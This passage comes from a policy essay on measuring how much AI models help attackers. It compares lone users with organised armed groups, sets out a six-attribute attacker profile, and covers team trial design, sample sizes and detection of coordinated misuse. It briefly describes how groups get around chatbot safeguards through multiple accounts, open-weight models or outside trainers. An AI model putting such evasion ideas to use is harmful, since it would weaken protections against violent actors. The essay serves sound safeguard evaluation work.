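| Uplift ratio | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Expected successes without AI | 3.0 | 6.15 |
| Expected successes with AI | 8.1 | 9.6 |
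| Extra successes | 5.1 | 3.45 |

The ratio again makes AI look more helpful to lone users, although AI raises the chance of success by only 0.51 percentage points for each lone attempt, compared with 6.9 for each group attempt. Lone users account for more of the extra successes only because they make 20 times as many attempts. If they made 500 attempts instead of 1,000, they would account for about 2.6 extra successes, fewer than the groups.

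Suppose the groups lose a third of their gain because the people who ask the AI have to pass its advice on to the people who act. The groups' extra successes then fall from 3.45 to 2.3. With 500 lone attempts, that loss would be enough to give lone users more extra successes than the groups again.

The example so far treats every success as equally harmful. If a group's success did twice as much damage as a lone user's, the groups' 3.45 extra successes would count as 6.9, more than the lone users' 5.1. After the loss in transmission, they would count as 4.6, less than the lone users' total. AI might also prompt attempts by people who otherwise would not have tried, and no test of skill can detect that. Another 100 lone attempts with AI would add 0.81 expected successes.

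Without figures for the number of attempted attacks, developers cannot tell whether a given amount of uplift is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's threshold for not specifying whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. In the example, more than 99 percent of lone users fail even with AI, but AI still leads to five extra attacks.

Chan and colleagues make a similar point about states, which may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, but more in absolute terms. They recommend that researchers report uplift separately for different kinds of user instead of extrapolating from one test. For armed groups, police and researchers would also have to estimate how many groups are trying, how often, and what they are trying to do. Those estimates would be rough, but a trial with students cannot replace them,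 even if it produces a precise ratio.

### Six ways to describe an attacker

Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker they are worried about by six attributes, and do so before they design a test. He divides each attribute into four or five levels:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Questions an ordinary chatbot | Extends what anyone thought AI could do |
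| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing about the subject | Has mastered it |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster does everything | An institution of 100 or more people preserves its knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure | Only what the public can get | Large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | More than six months |

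Describing an attacker's skills and resources separately is more useful than calling somebody "moderately capable", because attackers are often strong in one respect and weak in another. One of Zhang's examples is a microbiology graduate who works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory but little money. This person already knows the subject, so a test should measure whether AI can help with planning. Another is a criminal group of five hackers with moderate funds, less than a week and little knowledge of their target. Here the test should be whether AI can fill the gaps in their knowledge.

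In Zhang's terms, Boko Haram would score high on organisation and time horizon, but its members mostly used ordinary chatbots and had little technical knowledge. A graduate working alone in a trial would differ from them in nearly all of these respects, with more technical knowledge but less organisation and a shorter time horizon.

The levels can be combined in 12,500 ways, so a developer would have to choose a few profiles that matter. The scale for organisations also needs work. Zhang based it on Kilberg's four structures and added a range of sizes to each level, but size and structure do not always go together. A group of twenty may obey a strict commander, and a loose network may have 2,000 members. The six attributes also leave out who in the group may use the model and how many people an answer has to pass through. Both affect how much a group can gain, and developers could add them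 to a profile in two lines.

Zhang wants developers to publish these profiles in their safety policies and to explain, whenever they release a model, how each test matches them. An independent body would check this and keep a public register of which attackers the tests had covered, leaving out the dangerous details. The register would show if ten developers had all tested novices working alone and none had tested a group, though it would not by itself make any test more realistic.

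### Testing teams

In a RAND exercise, teams playing attackers planned biological attacks with or without an AI model. Chan and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The exercise used older models, and because it stopped at planning, it could not show whether a group would have carried the plans out.

A better trial would give the same harmless task to individuals and teams, each with and without AI. If AI helped teams about as much as individuals, researchers could keep using the cheaper individual tests. If not, they would know how wrong those tests were. Zhang recommends running several sessions, assigning members different roles, and giving participants time at the start to get used to the setting. He also suggests giving them whatever knowledge the attackers would already have, so that they don't fail at a step that wouldn't stop a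 real group. Chan and colleagues want separate results for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. This matters for teams because a group may plan well but explain the plan badly to the person with the tools.

Such trials would need too many people to measure rare successes directly. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 12.3 to 19.2 percent in the example, a trial would need about 430 teams with AI and 430 without, or over 4,000 people in teams of five. Detecting the lone users' rise from 0.3 to 0.81 percent would take about 3,300 people with AI and 3,300 without. Researchers would do better to choose a harmless task at which roughly half of teams succeed, such as repairing an unfamiliar machine. About 28 teams with AI and 28 without would be enough to detect a rise from 40 to 75 percent. Researchers would then have to judge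 how far the result applies to violence.

### Safeguards and evidence from the field

Developers should also test their safeguards against people who work together. A system that flags one worrying user may miss a project shared by several, and closing one account may do little to stop a group that has others. Anthropic recommends that safeguards against new chemical and biological weapons withstand even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. A large insurgency with little technical training might not fit that description, but it has enough people to keep trying.

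Searching for coordinated users can also flag harmless groups, because students with the same homework and scientists in the same laboratory ask related questions from different accounts. Suppose there are 10 million harmless groups of users and ten dangerous ones. A detector that caught nine of the dangerous groups and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones would produce 10,000 false alarms. Developers would therefore need people to review the alarms before closing accounts or calling the police, and limits on how much private conversation those reviewers could read.

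Field evidence can make both kinds of test more realistic. In the interviews, former Boko Haram members described AI units, restricted access and foreign trainers, which a developer would not have learned about from a trial with students. Similar interviews in other conflicts could show which arrangements are common, especially if researchers could check the accounts against company, police and court records.

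### Cost, ethics and the lone attacker

Money is a smaller obstacle to such trials than it seems. The essay for METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial between those of two leading biology benchmarks, which cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so adding another model is fairly simple. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials. Trials with expert teams would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the work is new. Researchers could reduce the recruitment problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it. Each expert then serves as their own comparison, so differences in experience between experts matter less.

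The ethical difficulties are more serious. Trials that ask teams to practise dangerous work could train the wrong people, so the tasks have to be harmless. A trial that found the best way for a group to organise its use of AI would also help any armed group that read the results. Researchers can avoid this by measuring whether AI helps teams without searching for the arrangement that helps most, and by sharing sensitive details only with people who need them. Former fighters who give interviews may face revenge or prosecution for what they say.

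Focusing on groups could also lead developers to neglect individuals, which would be a mistake. Many of the known attackers who used AI acted alone, and a lone attacker may have nobody else to ask. An organisation refused by a chatbot can turn to a foreign trainer, a captured manual or an open-weight model that one of its members knows how to run. Some individuals can do the same, but many will give up or make do with something worse. Safeguards on commercial chatbots may therefore prevent a larger share of the harm from individuals than of the harm from groups.

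Suppose again that there are 500 lone attempts, so AI adds about 2.6 successful attacks by lone users and 3.45 by groups. If safeguards remove half of the lone users' gain but only a fifth of the groups', they prevent about 1.3 attacks by lone users and 0.7 by groups. Groups would then be the larger danger, even though the safeguards would prevent more attacks by lone users. A developer with those figures should keep considering the competent lone user when designing safeguards, but stop treating that user's failures as evidence that organisations will fail too.
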